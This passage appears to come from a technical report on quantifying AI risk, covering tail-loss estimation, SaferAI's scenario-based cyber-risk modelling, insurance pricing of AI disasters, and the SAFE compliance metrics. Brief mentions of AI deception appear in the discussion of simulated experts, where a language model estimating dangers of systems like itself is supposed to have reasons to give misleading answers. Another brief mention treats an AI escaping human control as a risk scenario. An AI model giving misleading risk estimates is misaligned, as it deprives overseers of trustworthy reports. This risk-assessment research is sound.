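When the tail index is 1, doubling the size of a loss halves the chance of exceeding it. Losses of $1 million to $2 million, $2 million to $4 million, and $4 million to $8 million then each add the same amount to the average. These bands continue without end, so the average is infinite. When the index is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

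Real losses have a limit, if only because the world contains a finite amount of property and people, but the ES then depends on where the analyst sets that limit. The analyst could not determine the right limit from an ordinary loss record. With an index of 1 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the 95% VaR is $20,000. Capping losses at $1 billion gives an ES of about $236,000, and capping them at $1 trillion gives about $375,000.

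The usual estimate of ES is the average of the worst 5% of observations, which is always finite, even when the average loss is infinite. Acerbi and Tasche proved that this estimate converges to the true ES as data accumulate, but only if the average loss is finite. Otherwise it tends to keep rising as larger losses occur, and after each one the earlier estimate looks too low.

Even when ES is finite, its estimate depends on few observations. A record of 1,000 losses contains only 50 in the worst 5%. The Hill estimator, a standard way to estimate the tail index a from the k largest losses, has a standard error of about a/√k. If it gives an index of 1.5 from 50 losses, the 95% range is about 1.08 to 1.92, so ES could be anywhere from 2 to 13 times VaR. With only ten extreme losses, the range would be 0.57 to 2.43, which includes values for which ES is infinite. Estimating the index to within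 10% would take about 380 extreme losses, or roughly 7,700 losses in all.

Only ten of the 1,498 AI incidents that Giudici and colleagues scored had the top rating for direct financial harm, and the ratings are grades rather than amounts of money. Work such as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for ways to estimate the chance of a rare failure without first finding an input that causes it, but these methods would not measure how much the failure costs.

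A standard could avoid some of these problems by splitting the tail in two. The developer would report ES for losses up to a fixed cap, such as $100 million, where records from insurers and similar industries may exist. It would separately report the probability of a loss above the cap, which it would have to estimate mainly from scenarios and expert judgement.

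## Estimating harm from scenarios and expert judgement

When a harm has never happened and there are no losses to count, an analyst can break it into steps and estimate each one. Some steps may be familiar ones, such as breaking into a hospital network, which criminals already do without AI. Specialists can judge how much an AI model would help them at each stage.

Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. The Reactor Safety Study used fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from one failure and follow what could happen next. SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, adapted the approach to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025.

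### Six steps from a scenario to a loss

SaferAI's method goes as follows.

1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI's categories for cybersecurity allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, so it keeps a small set that is realistic, mostly common in the past and likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the harm from a success.
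3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using past records and case studies.
4. Pick measurements of AI systems, usually benchmark scores, that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the yearly harm.

The harm that AI adds is the harm with AI minus the harm without it. This subtraction does not work for a scenario in which an AI system escapes human control, because that scenario has no version without AI.

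Splitting a scenario into finer steps makes each estimate easier and shows where a defence would help most. It can also lower accuracy, because the analyst will leave out some of the routes an attacker could take, and experts who picture different attacks may give inconsistent probabilities.

A specialist reviews each set of estimates for the world without AI. SaferAI tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past cases.

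### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminal groups attack small medical clinics, lock their patient records and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of breaking in | 30% | 40% | × 1.33 |
| Probability of then reaching the records | 50% | 55% | × 1.1 |
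| Probability of then locking them and defeating the backups | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Probability that the whole attack succeeds | 6% | 11% | × 1.83 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | × 1.25 |
| Harm per year | $12 million | $49.5 million | × 4.1 |

A group can break in by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time without AI, or through a flaw in the clinic's software, which works 12.5% of the time. If the group tries both and the results are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.875 = 30%. The later steps must also succeed, so the probability that the whole attack succeeds is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%.

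AI raises the harm about fourfold, although no single factor doubles. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the increase can be calculated by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of the total increase. The higher success rate accounts for 43% (ln 1.83 / ln 4.125), and more frequent attempts account for 29%.

To carry uncertainty through the calculation, each factor needs a range. Suppose experts are 90% sure that the numbers of groups and attempts with AI are each within a factor of 2 of the best guess, the success rate within a factor of 1.5 and the damage within a factor of 3. Monte Carlo simulation can combine these ranges, but if the errors are independent and follow lognormal curves, a formula gives the same answer. The 90% range for the harm extends in each direction from the best guess by a factor of

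exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 4.6

The column without AI in the next table assumes smaller errors, with factors of 1.5, 1.5, 1.3 and 2.

| Harm per year | Without AI | With AI, independent errors | With AI, errors that move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess (median) | $12 million | $49.5 million | $49.5 million |
| 90% range | $5 million to $31 million | $11 million to $228 million | $3 million to $891 million |
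| Expected harm (average) | $14 million | $76 million | $232 million |
| Probability of more than $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 34% |

Multiplying the best guesses understates the expected harm, because errors can add hundreds of millions of dollars but can subtract at most $49.5 million. If experts who overrate AI do so for every factor, as in the last column, the expected harm triples even though the best guesses are the same. SaferAI partly accounts for this by taking all the factors in each round of the simulation from the same expert.

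These ranges reflect uncertainty about the average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. SaferAI therefore expects its method to understate heavy-tailed losses and recommends modelling them separately.

### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

The figures for a world with AI are the hardest to obtain, because nobody has measured how often criminals succeed with a given model. SaferAI uses benchmark tasks as a stand-in. It asks experts how likely a group with full access to a model is to break in, if a given task is the hardest that the model solves more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analyst fills in the values between them. When a company releases a new model, the analyst finds the hardest task it solves that reliably and reads off the probability.

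A pilot study earlier in 2025 had tried this with one factor and one benchmark, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to nine complete scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

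They considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used Cybench and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rejected most of the others because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or because a language model did the scoring. If that model were replaced, old and new scores would not be comparable.

For the small-company ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part. With ten factors and five tasks for each, a full round required 50 answers from every expert. For each answer, the expert gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. Research on elicitation suggests that this format reduces overconfidence.

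The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they respected the others' opinions. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts gave outlying estimates without expressing more uncertainty. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for every task.

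### Simulated experts

A Delphi study takes weeks or months, and nine scenarios need thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security specialists. The model also estimated the small-company scenario, so its estimates can be compared with those of the human experts.

The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 0.3³, or under 3%, of the human figure. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

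The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did, perhaps because one model played all five, so their opinions were not independent. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one, which is inconsistent because they were told in the question that a model able to solve the harder task can also solve the easier one.

The main results are subject to these faults. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and phishing had the largest increase. The estimates were higher still for an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse, and no single factor explained the increases across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

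In October 2025, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the estimates for a system that solves every task are probably more relevant now. The phishing result needs particular caution, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts thought that unreliable AI tools might slow attackers down, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. Murray and colleagues used the PERT distribution for quantities, which has a mean of

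(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that a ransom without AI is between $0 and $20 million, and most likely $1 million, with a mean of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that a ransom with AI is between $0.5 million and $3 million, and most likely $1.5 million, with a mean of about $1.6 million. The most likely ransom has risen by half, but the expected ransom has fallen by 60% because the expert left out the long upper tail. Murray and colleagues observed this kind of narrowing. An analyst could prevent much of it by asking the expert how much AI changes each factor and applying that change to the original distribution.

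The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model and that defenders do not improve, both of which tend to make the estimated risk too high. The low simulated quantities make it too low, and nobody knows which errors are larger.

### Bands instead of precise numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* estimates risk more cautiously, in broad bands such as orders of magnitude. In traditional probabilistic risk assessment, which uses tools such as fault trees, an analyst of a power grid can list the generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. A neural network has no such list of parts, and its behaviour can change with a new release or further training. Assessors therefore choose bands for likelihood and severity and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into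 a report card.

This framework is also broader than SaferAI's method, which selects a few scenarios and studies them closely. Assessors work through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and areas of impact, tracing paths forwards from each feature to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that could cause them. They consider harm from incompetence as well as competence, so the assessment includes both a chatbot that misreads symptoms and one that helps a hacker. SaferAI objects that this can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

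Likelihood comes from a product of three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands show uncertainty, but multiplying them widens the range quickly. If the three terms lie between 10% and 100%, 1% and 10%, and 0.1% and 1%, their product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. That range is narrow enough to separate a remote risk from an urgent one, but it cannot show whether the risk is below a limit that falls inside it. Bands would also show little of the benefit of a defence that halved the risk.

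The extra precision of SaferAI's figures is useful only if it is justified. In the clinic example, the 90% range with AI runs from $11 million to $228 million, more than an order of magnitude, even though the errors are independent. Bands seem sufficient for deciding which risks to study first, and a detailed model is worth the extra work for comparing ways to reduce a particular risk.

### Where specialists agree and differ

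*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Developers of both SaferAI's method and the framework based on bands helped write the report, so it is not an outside review, but it discusses weaknesses frankly.

The participants broadly agreed that benchmark scores do not measure risk, and they wanted benchmarks built for particular scenarios. They also expected the field to need several risk models, as in weather forecasting, where combining models gives better-calibrated probabilities. An estimate is more credible when models with different assumptions produce similar results, and any differences between the results show which assumption matters.

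Models can also give different estimates of harm and still support the same decision. In the clinic example, better backups that halve the success rate would halve the expected harm, whether an attack costs $250,000 or $2.5 million. They would therefore reduce harm more than a measure that cut attempts by a third.

Current risk models cover only some of the ways that harm could happen, so the workshop suggested that many of them in effect give a lower bound on total risk. If that lower bound is above the limit set in a safety standard, there is reason to stop a release, but an estimate below the limit does not show that the system is safe.

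Participants agreed less about how detailed the models should be. Detailed models can represent the real sequence of events more closely, but several participants doubted that the data justified them and warned of a false sense of accuracy. A model with five factors has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten factors has 45. Most current models assume the factors are uncorrelated, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

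Participants also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few people know both AI and a field such as biology well. Skilled general forecasters might do as well as these experts on some questions, but nobody has shown that they can judge a technical step in a cyberattack. Some participants distrusted experts simulated by language models, while others wanted to test them because human experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues add that this approach is circular, since a language model would be estimating the dangers of systems like itself and might one day have reasons to give misleading answers. Using a different developer's model would not remove this problem if the models shared training data and blind spots.

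Nobody had a complete way to validate models of unprecedented disasters. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but an unprecedented disaster has no past outcomes to compare with. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of the model instead. In an uplift study, for example, one group of novices attempts a hacking task with an AI model and another attempts it without one. Comparing their success rates directly tests one step of a scenario. Participants also thought that analysts should update their models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, as well as on fixed dates.

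### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Unlike experts in a workshop, insurers lose money if their estimates are wrong. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose applying insurers' skills to AI. They wrote in August, four months after the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss the threats from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

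Their precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the US government set up after the September 2001 attacks. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions also give the wind speed. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider.

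The insurers calculate their losses and how the cost would be split between themselves and the government. The total exceeded $240 billion in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version would apply the same procedure to AI disasters, and officials could use the scenarios to look for countermeasures even if the loss estimates were rough.

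In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this exercise provides a scenario and its damage but no probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. A loss estimate alone cannot do that, because it doesn't depend on how likely the disaster is.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, had described a fuller version in which one team writes scenarios and underwriters estimate both their probability and their cost. They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is

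X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters by then and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters occur at an average rate of λ a year, the expected yearly loss is λ times the average loss per disaster.

The analysis divides disasters into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate from past records alone covers only the first group. Suppose that these disasters cost $50 million a year on average, and that underwriters give an imagined $40 billion disaster a probability of 1 in 200 a year. Including that disaster adds $200 million a year, which raises the estimate to $250 million. Disasters that nobody has imagined still count as zero, but each new scenario makes that group smaller. The analysis also supports keeping the people who write scenarios independent of the underwriters, and including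 enough detail about causes and defences for others to judge each scenario.

Insurers may have too little evidence to estimate harm from AI well. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, insurers lack the data that all pricing requires on how often losses occur and how large they are, and even cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Carpenter and colleagues reply that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001, yet terrorism insurance is now a thriving industry. But the government bears most of the extreme terrorism losses, so the industry's growth does not show that insurers can estimate them. Their better argument is that many of the damages from AI would be familiar. For example, a week without cloud services costs a hospital about the same whether terrorists or an AI system caused the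 failure.

The exercise therefore looks most useful for estimating severity. It would still miss harms that nobody insures, and it would be weakest for a chain of disasters across several countries, which the essay acknowledges could be far larger than most terrorist attacks.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can be based on past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Human extinction has no past cases, and no theory predicts how AI would cause it. They regard personal judgements of the probability as little more than guesses expressed as numbers.

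The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* describes a deeper problem with advanced AI, which is that people cannot even list all the possible events.

Experience does little to settle disagreements about rare events. Suppose one expert puts the annual probability of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, so that their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of 100. The chance of ten years without the disaster is 99.0% if the first expert is right and 99.99% if the second is, so a decade without it barely favours the second.

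Breaking a scenario into steps makes expert estimates partly testable, because some of the steps are common enough to study. If experts disagree over whether AI raises the chance of a break-in from 30% to 40%, an uplift study with several hundred attempts in each group could resolve the disagreement. Some predictions can also be checked against real events. One of SaferAI's models predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see whether it happens.

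Another reply is that governments and companies have to decide anyway. A company that releases a model has in effect judged its risk acceptable, and a published estimate lets others find the assumption they disagree with. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing numbers they consider too uncertain to act on directly.

These replies answer the objection well for cybercrime, which has past cases and steps that people can test, but they do little to answer it for human extinction. Even for cybercrime, the tenfold gap between human and simulated experts is a reason for caution. A regulator could reasonably use such estimates to rank defences and decide what to measure next, but has much less reason to make a company's right to release a model depend on whether the estimate is $90 million or $110 million.

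### Accidents in which no step fails

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) makes a different criticism, based on the system safety tradition in engineering. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system, which includes the people who operate it, the people it affects and the organisation's aims, as well as the AI model and its software. Showing that a model is reliable therefore doesn't establish that its use is safe. Dobbe draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who has long criticised accident models based on chains of events because harm can arise from interactions between parts that all work as intended.

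The medical chatbot could cause an accident of this kind. Suppose it correctly tells patients with worrying symptoms to phone their clinic. Because the chatbot handles most routine questions, the clinic has cut its telephone staff to save money. Patients now wait an hour, and one of those who give up dies of a heart attack at home. The chatbot gave good advice, and the clinic made a sensible decision given the figures it had. An analyst who considered only scenarios that begin with the chatbot giving dangerous advice would in effect assign this death a probability of zero.

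Risk models can include some interactions. SaferAI connects its factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, and an analyst could add staffing as a common cause of several delays. But standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, and this accident has one, in which good advice leads to more use, more use leads to fewer staff, and fewer staff make the same advice dangerous. Jackson and colleagues mention simulating many interacting people and organisations instead, though a more dynamic model would need more inputs that nobody has measured. SaferAI does not claim that its method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

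The objection is a good reason not to treat a set of event chains as a complete account of risk, but a weaker reason to stop using them for attacks that follow a sequence, such as ransomware. System safety analysis identifies hazards and ways to control them but does not by itself produce a probability, so a regulator who wanted a numerical limit would still need another method. An analyst could start with system safety analysis, fix the hazards that have an obvious remedy, such as a minimum number of telephone staff, and then build scenarios for the rest.

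## Combining several measures into one compliance score

When a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, its regulator may ask whether the model predicts well, copes with faulty data, treats groups alike and makes decisions that staff can explain. Paolo Giudici and other statisticians, many of them at the University of Pavia, developed the SAFE metrics to score each of these properties between 0 and 1. SAFE stands for security, accuracy, fairness and explainability.

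### Accuracy as a ranking

Rank graduation accuracy (RGA) compares the order in which a model ranks cases with their true order. Giudici and Raffinetti (2024), in *RGA*, give a formula that amounts to

RGA = (M − W) / (B − W)

M is the sum of the actual outcomes, each multiplied by its case's rank when the cases are ordered from lowest prediction to highest. B is the same sum with the cases ordered from lowest actual outcome to highest, which is the best possible ranking, and W is the sum with that order reversed.

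Suppose four loans cost a bank $0, $1,000, $2,000 and $5,000 in losses, and its model puts the two middle loans the wrong way round. In thousands of dollars,

M = 1×0 + 2×2 + 3×1 + 4×5 = 27

B = 1×0 + 2×1 + 3×2 + 4×5 = 28

W = 1×5 + 2×2 + 3×1 + 4×0 = 12

so RGA is 15/16, or 0.94. If the model had confused the two largest losses instead, RGA would be 0.81, because the mistake involves more money. A perfect ranking gets 1, a reversed one gets 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

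For yes-or-no outcomes, RGA equals the AUC, a standard measure of how often a model gives a higher risk to a random borrower who defaults than to a random borrower who repays. Suppose four borrowers, in order of rising predicted risk, repay, default, repay and default. M is 6, B is 7 and W is 3, so RGA is 0.75. The AUC is also 0.75, because the model correctly ranks three of the four pairs that match a borrower who defaults with one who repays. Unlike the AUC, RGA also works for outcomes that are amounts or grades.

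In *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Giudici compares two models in personal lending. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an average RGA of 0.75 after training on 30,000 examples. A GPT language model averaged 0.61 with no examples and 0.67 with 100.

RGA's weakness is that it uses only the order of the predictions. If a bank halved every predicted probability of default, RGA would stay the same, but the bank would expect half as many defaults and might set aside too little money. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a model of bank employees' pay rises that had an RGA of 0.89 but explained only 40% of the variance in the actual amounts.

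### Robustness, explainability and fairness

The other metrics reuse the formula with different inputs. Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025), in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, write the general version, for any two lists of values Y and Z, as

RGX(Y, Z) = 1 − ∫|L_(Y,Z) − L_Y| / ∫|L′_Y − L_Y|

L_Y is the Lorenz curve, which adds up the values of Y from smallest to largest. L′_Y adds them up from largest to smallest, and L_(Y,Z) adds them up in the order of Z. For RGA, Y is the actual outcomes and Z is the predictions.

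Rank graduation robustness (RGR) compares a model's original predictions with its predictions after the input data change. If a model gives four applicants default risks of 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%, and errors in the data reverse the order of the middle two, RGR is (510 − 270)/(530 − 270), or 0.92.

Rank graduation explainability (RGE) compares a model's original predictions with those it makes after one or more input variables are removed. In safeai, a software package for these metrics, a higher RGE means that the predictions change less. *Correlation Metrics* uses the opposite direction, so a higher value means that the variable is more important. A standard would have to specify which direction it uses.

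RGE is a narrow measure of explainability in either direction, because it does not examine a system's explanations. A model with many overlapping inputs can keep its ranking after losing several of them, even if a loan officer cannot tell why it refused a particular applicant. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) argued that a metric for the EU's AI Act should measure how far a system's explanations help people assess the risks to their rights.

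*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) measures fairness by whether large prediction errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. An error is the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a 20% prediction for an event that occurs has an error of 0.8. The method sorts all applicants by error and plots each group's cumulative error as a curve. The fairness score, RGF, is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between the groups' curves to the overall inequality in errors. Unlike many common fairness measures, RGF doesn't depend on where a bank sets the cut-off between approval and refusal.

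Unequal group sizes distort this score. If errors follow the same pattern in both groups, the formulas imply an RGF of about 1 − |π₁ − π₂|/2 in a large sample, where π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of applicants. The score would be 1 for groups of equal size but 0.6 for a 90% majority and a 10% minority, even with no unfairness. Atif and Giudici therefore add a test that shuffles the group labels many times to find how large a gap chance would produce with groups of those sizes. On US mortgage data, the test rejected the hypothesis of fairness for all four models they tried. A regulator would do better to rely on the test than on the raw score.

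### From three curves to one score

Accuracy, robustness and explainability each depend on how severely the model is tested. Giudici and Vasily Kolesnikov therefore calculate each metric at increasing severities, which gives three curves. For robustness, they swap the highest and lowest values of each input variable for a growing share of applicants. For explainability, they remove more and more variables. For accuracy, they divide the applicants into segments by predicted score and subtract each segment's contribution to RGA in turn.

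If each curve has L points, with heights aᵢ for accuracy, eⱼ for explainability and rₖ for robustness, the compliance score is

V = (1/L³) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ m(aᵢ, eⱼ, rₖ)

where m is some kind of mean. The formula takes the mean of every possible combination of three points and then averages the results. With the arithmetic mean, all this reduces to the average height of the three curves. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, treats a weak component more harshly. The quadratic mean, the square root of the average square, is more lenient.

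| Components | Arithmetic | Geometric | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The choice of mean can reverse a ranking. Giudici gives scores for several neural networks that predict the price of bitcoin, including a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a gated recurrent unit (GRU). The next table shows the two means calculated from those scores.

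| Network | Robustness | Accuracy | Explainability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.105 |
| GRU | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.044 |

The GRU ranks first by arithmetic mean, but the MLP ranks first by geometric mean, even though its forecast error is more than twice as large. Giudici's summary figure matches 1 minus the product of the three scores, which also ranks the MLP first. Because the scores are not probabilities, this figure is not the chance of failing at least one requirement, as it would be if they were independent probabilities of meeting each one.

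### Correlated errors

Giudici and Kolesnikov reported the compliance score without a margin of error. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) adds one. This is difficult mainly because all three components come from the same test cases. A sample that happens to contain many easy applicants may raise all three together, in which case their errors add up instead of partly cancelling out.

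A paired bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in a combined score. For a test set of 300 applicants, a computer draws 300 at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates every component from that same draw. The results of 2,000 draws give an interval for the score and the correlations between the components' errors.

Let R be the width of the interval with these correlations divided by its width without them. Then

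R² = 1 + (p_eff − 1)ρ̄

Here ρ̄ is the average correlation between the components' errors, with more weight on pairs that contribute more to the uncertainty. The effective number of components is

p_eff = (Σ gₖσₖ)² / Σ (gₖσₖ)²

where σₖ is the standard error of component k and gₖ is how much the score changes per unit change in that component. If three components contribute equally to the uncertainty, p_eff is 3. If one contributes all of it, p_eff is 1 and the correlations don't matter.

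Sokolov and colleagues illustrate this with two credit models that they tested on the same 300 applicants. The models score 0.913 and 0.906, and the score for the pair is the product, 0.827. The correlation between their errors is 0.712 and the two models contribute almost equally, so p_eff is about 2, R² is about 1.71 and R is about 1.31. Assuming independence gives an interval 0.061 wide, but the correct width is 0.061 × 1.31, or 0.080.

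The correction is much smaller when one component contributes most of the uncertainty. For the first of these models, the standard errors are 0.0294 for accuracy, 0.0069 for robustness and 0.00095 for explainability, so p_eff is about 1.5 in a plain average of the three. With the correlations that Sokolov and colleagues report, ρ̄ is about 0.15 and the interval widens by 4%.

They also ran simulations in which they knew the true score. In nine scenarios with 100 to 800 test cases, they repeated the study 1,000 times and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained that score. The paired method's intervals did so in 94.1% to 97.1% of runs, while intervals that assumed independence did so in 80.2% to 99.8%. Coverage was low when correlations were positive, because the intervals assuming independence were too narrow, and high when correlations were negative, because they were wider than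 necessary. At 80.2% coverage, a regulator's interval would miss the true score about one time in five, instead of the expected one in twenty.

### The German credit results

Sokolov and colleagues then applied the curve-based score to a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records, using 700 for training and 300 for testing. They compared logistic regression with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. TOPSIS, their fourth way of combining the metrics, measures how close a model is to an ideal result and how far from the worst one.

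| Method | Logistic regression (95% interval) | Random forest (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.631 (0.603 to 0.661) | 0.672 (0.646 to 0.700) |
| Geometric | 0.535 (0.492 to 0.567) | 0.601 (0.567 to 0.632) |
| Quadratic | 0.699 (0.678 to 0.725) | 0.721 (0.701 to 0.746) |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357 to 0.406) | 0.415 (0.394 to 0.438) |

Assuming independence would have changed the width of these intervals by at most about 3%, and would usually have made them slightly too wide. The choice of method matters far more. Logistic regression scores between 0.38 and 0.70 depending on the method, while the widest interval in the table spans 0.075.

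Other technical choices have similarly large effects. The 95% interval accounts for chance in the test sample but not for any of these choices. The score of 0.913 in the earlier example is also a geometric mean for the same kind of model on the same test data, but it is much higher than 0.535 because it uses one value for each metric instead of a curve that falls as the test gets harder. safeai offers two ways to draw the accuracy curve, and according to its documentation, the area under the curve depends on which one the analyst uses. In a second application, to a simulated AI agent, testing robustness with random noise instead of swapped values raised every score by between 1.1 and 3.4 times the width of its interval.

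Sokolov and colleagues propose recording the choices in an uncertainty certificate, modelled on the calibration certificates of measuring instruments. The signed and dated file identifies the model and test data and gives the score, its interval, the components and their covariances. It also states how the components were combined and what type of disturbance the robustness test used.

In one example, an agent's actions go through one check beforehand and another afterwards. The agent scores 0.808, with an interval from 0.768 to 0.847, and its certificate expires after ninety days. If the minimum score is 0.75, the agent passes because the whole interval is above it. If the minimum is 0.80, the result is undecided because the interval includes it, and someone has to look further. Assuming independence would narrow the interval to 0.773 to 0.843, so with a minimum of 0.77 the agent would pass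 even though the evidence was inconclusive.

### What a regulator can learn from the score

Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti defend a common scale in *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*. They argue that the metrics all come from the same mathematics, apply to any machine learning method and express quality as a percentage of an ideal, and that anyone can reproduce them with published code. Atif and Giudici contrast this with "fragmented and incomparable indicators". There is also a practical argument for a single score, since an official with three separate numbers still has to weigh them somehow to choose between two systems, and a published formula at least makes the weighing visible.

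Using the same formula for several measures does not make their scores comparable. *Correlation Metrics* tested the pay model by swapping the top and bottom 5% of its input values. Robustness was 0.76 when measured by ranks and 0.04 when measured by the predicted amounts. Both scores are supposed to be shares of an ideal, but the model looks fairly robust by the first and very fragile by the second.

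Giving measures equal weights is also a value judgement, because it treats losing 0.1 of accuracy as being as bad as losing 0.1 of robustness. Whether that is right cannot be settled with test data, and a hospital and an advertising company could reasonably disagree about it. *Statistical Methods for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers schemes ranging from weighted means to formal decision theory, so the choice of method is still open.

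An average can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a credit model ranks borrowers no better than chance, with an RGA of 0.5, but has robustness and explainability scores close to 1. Its arithmetic mean is about 0.83 and its geometric mean about 0.79. Either would pass the 0.75 limit in the certificate example, although the model is useless. The score that Sokolov and colleagues analyse also leaves out fairness, so a model could discriminate without lowering its score.

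Even a well-chosen score measures the model's behaviour rather than harm because it leaves out exposure and severity, as do the metrics that Piorkowski and colleagues proposed. A score of 0.81 does not show how many people a bank wrongly refuses or how badly the refusals harm them.

The main alternative to a combined score is a separate minimum for each component. A sample report in Giudici's slides does this for accuracy, comparing an RGA of 0.6875 with an acceptable level of 0.6. A regulator could require the 95% lower confidence bound of every component to be above its minimum. A model with any component truly below its minimum would then have at most a 5% chance of passing, however the components are correlated, because it would have to pass that component's test.

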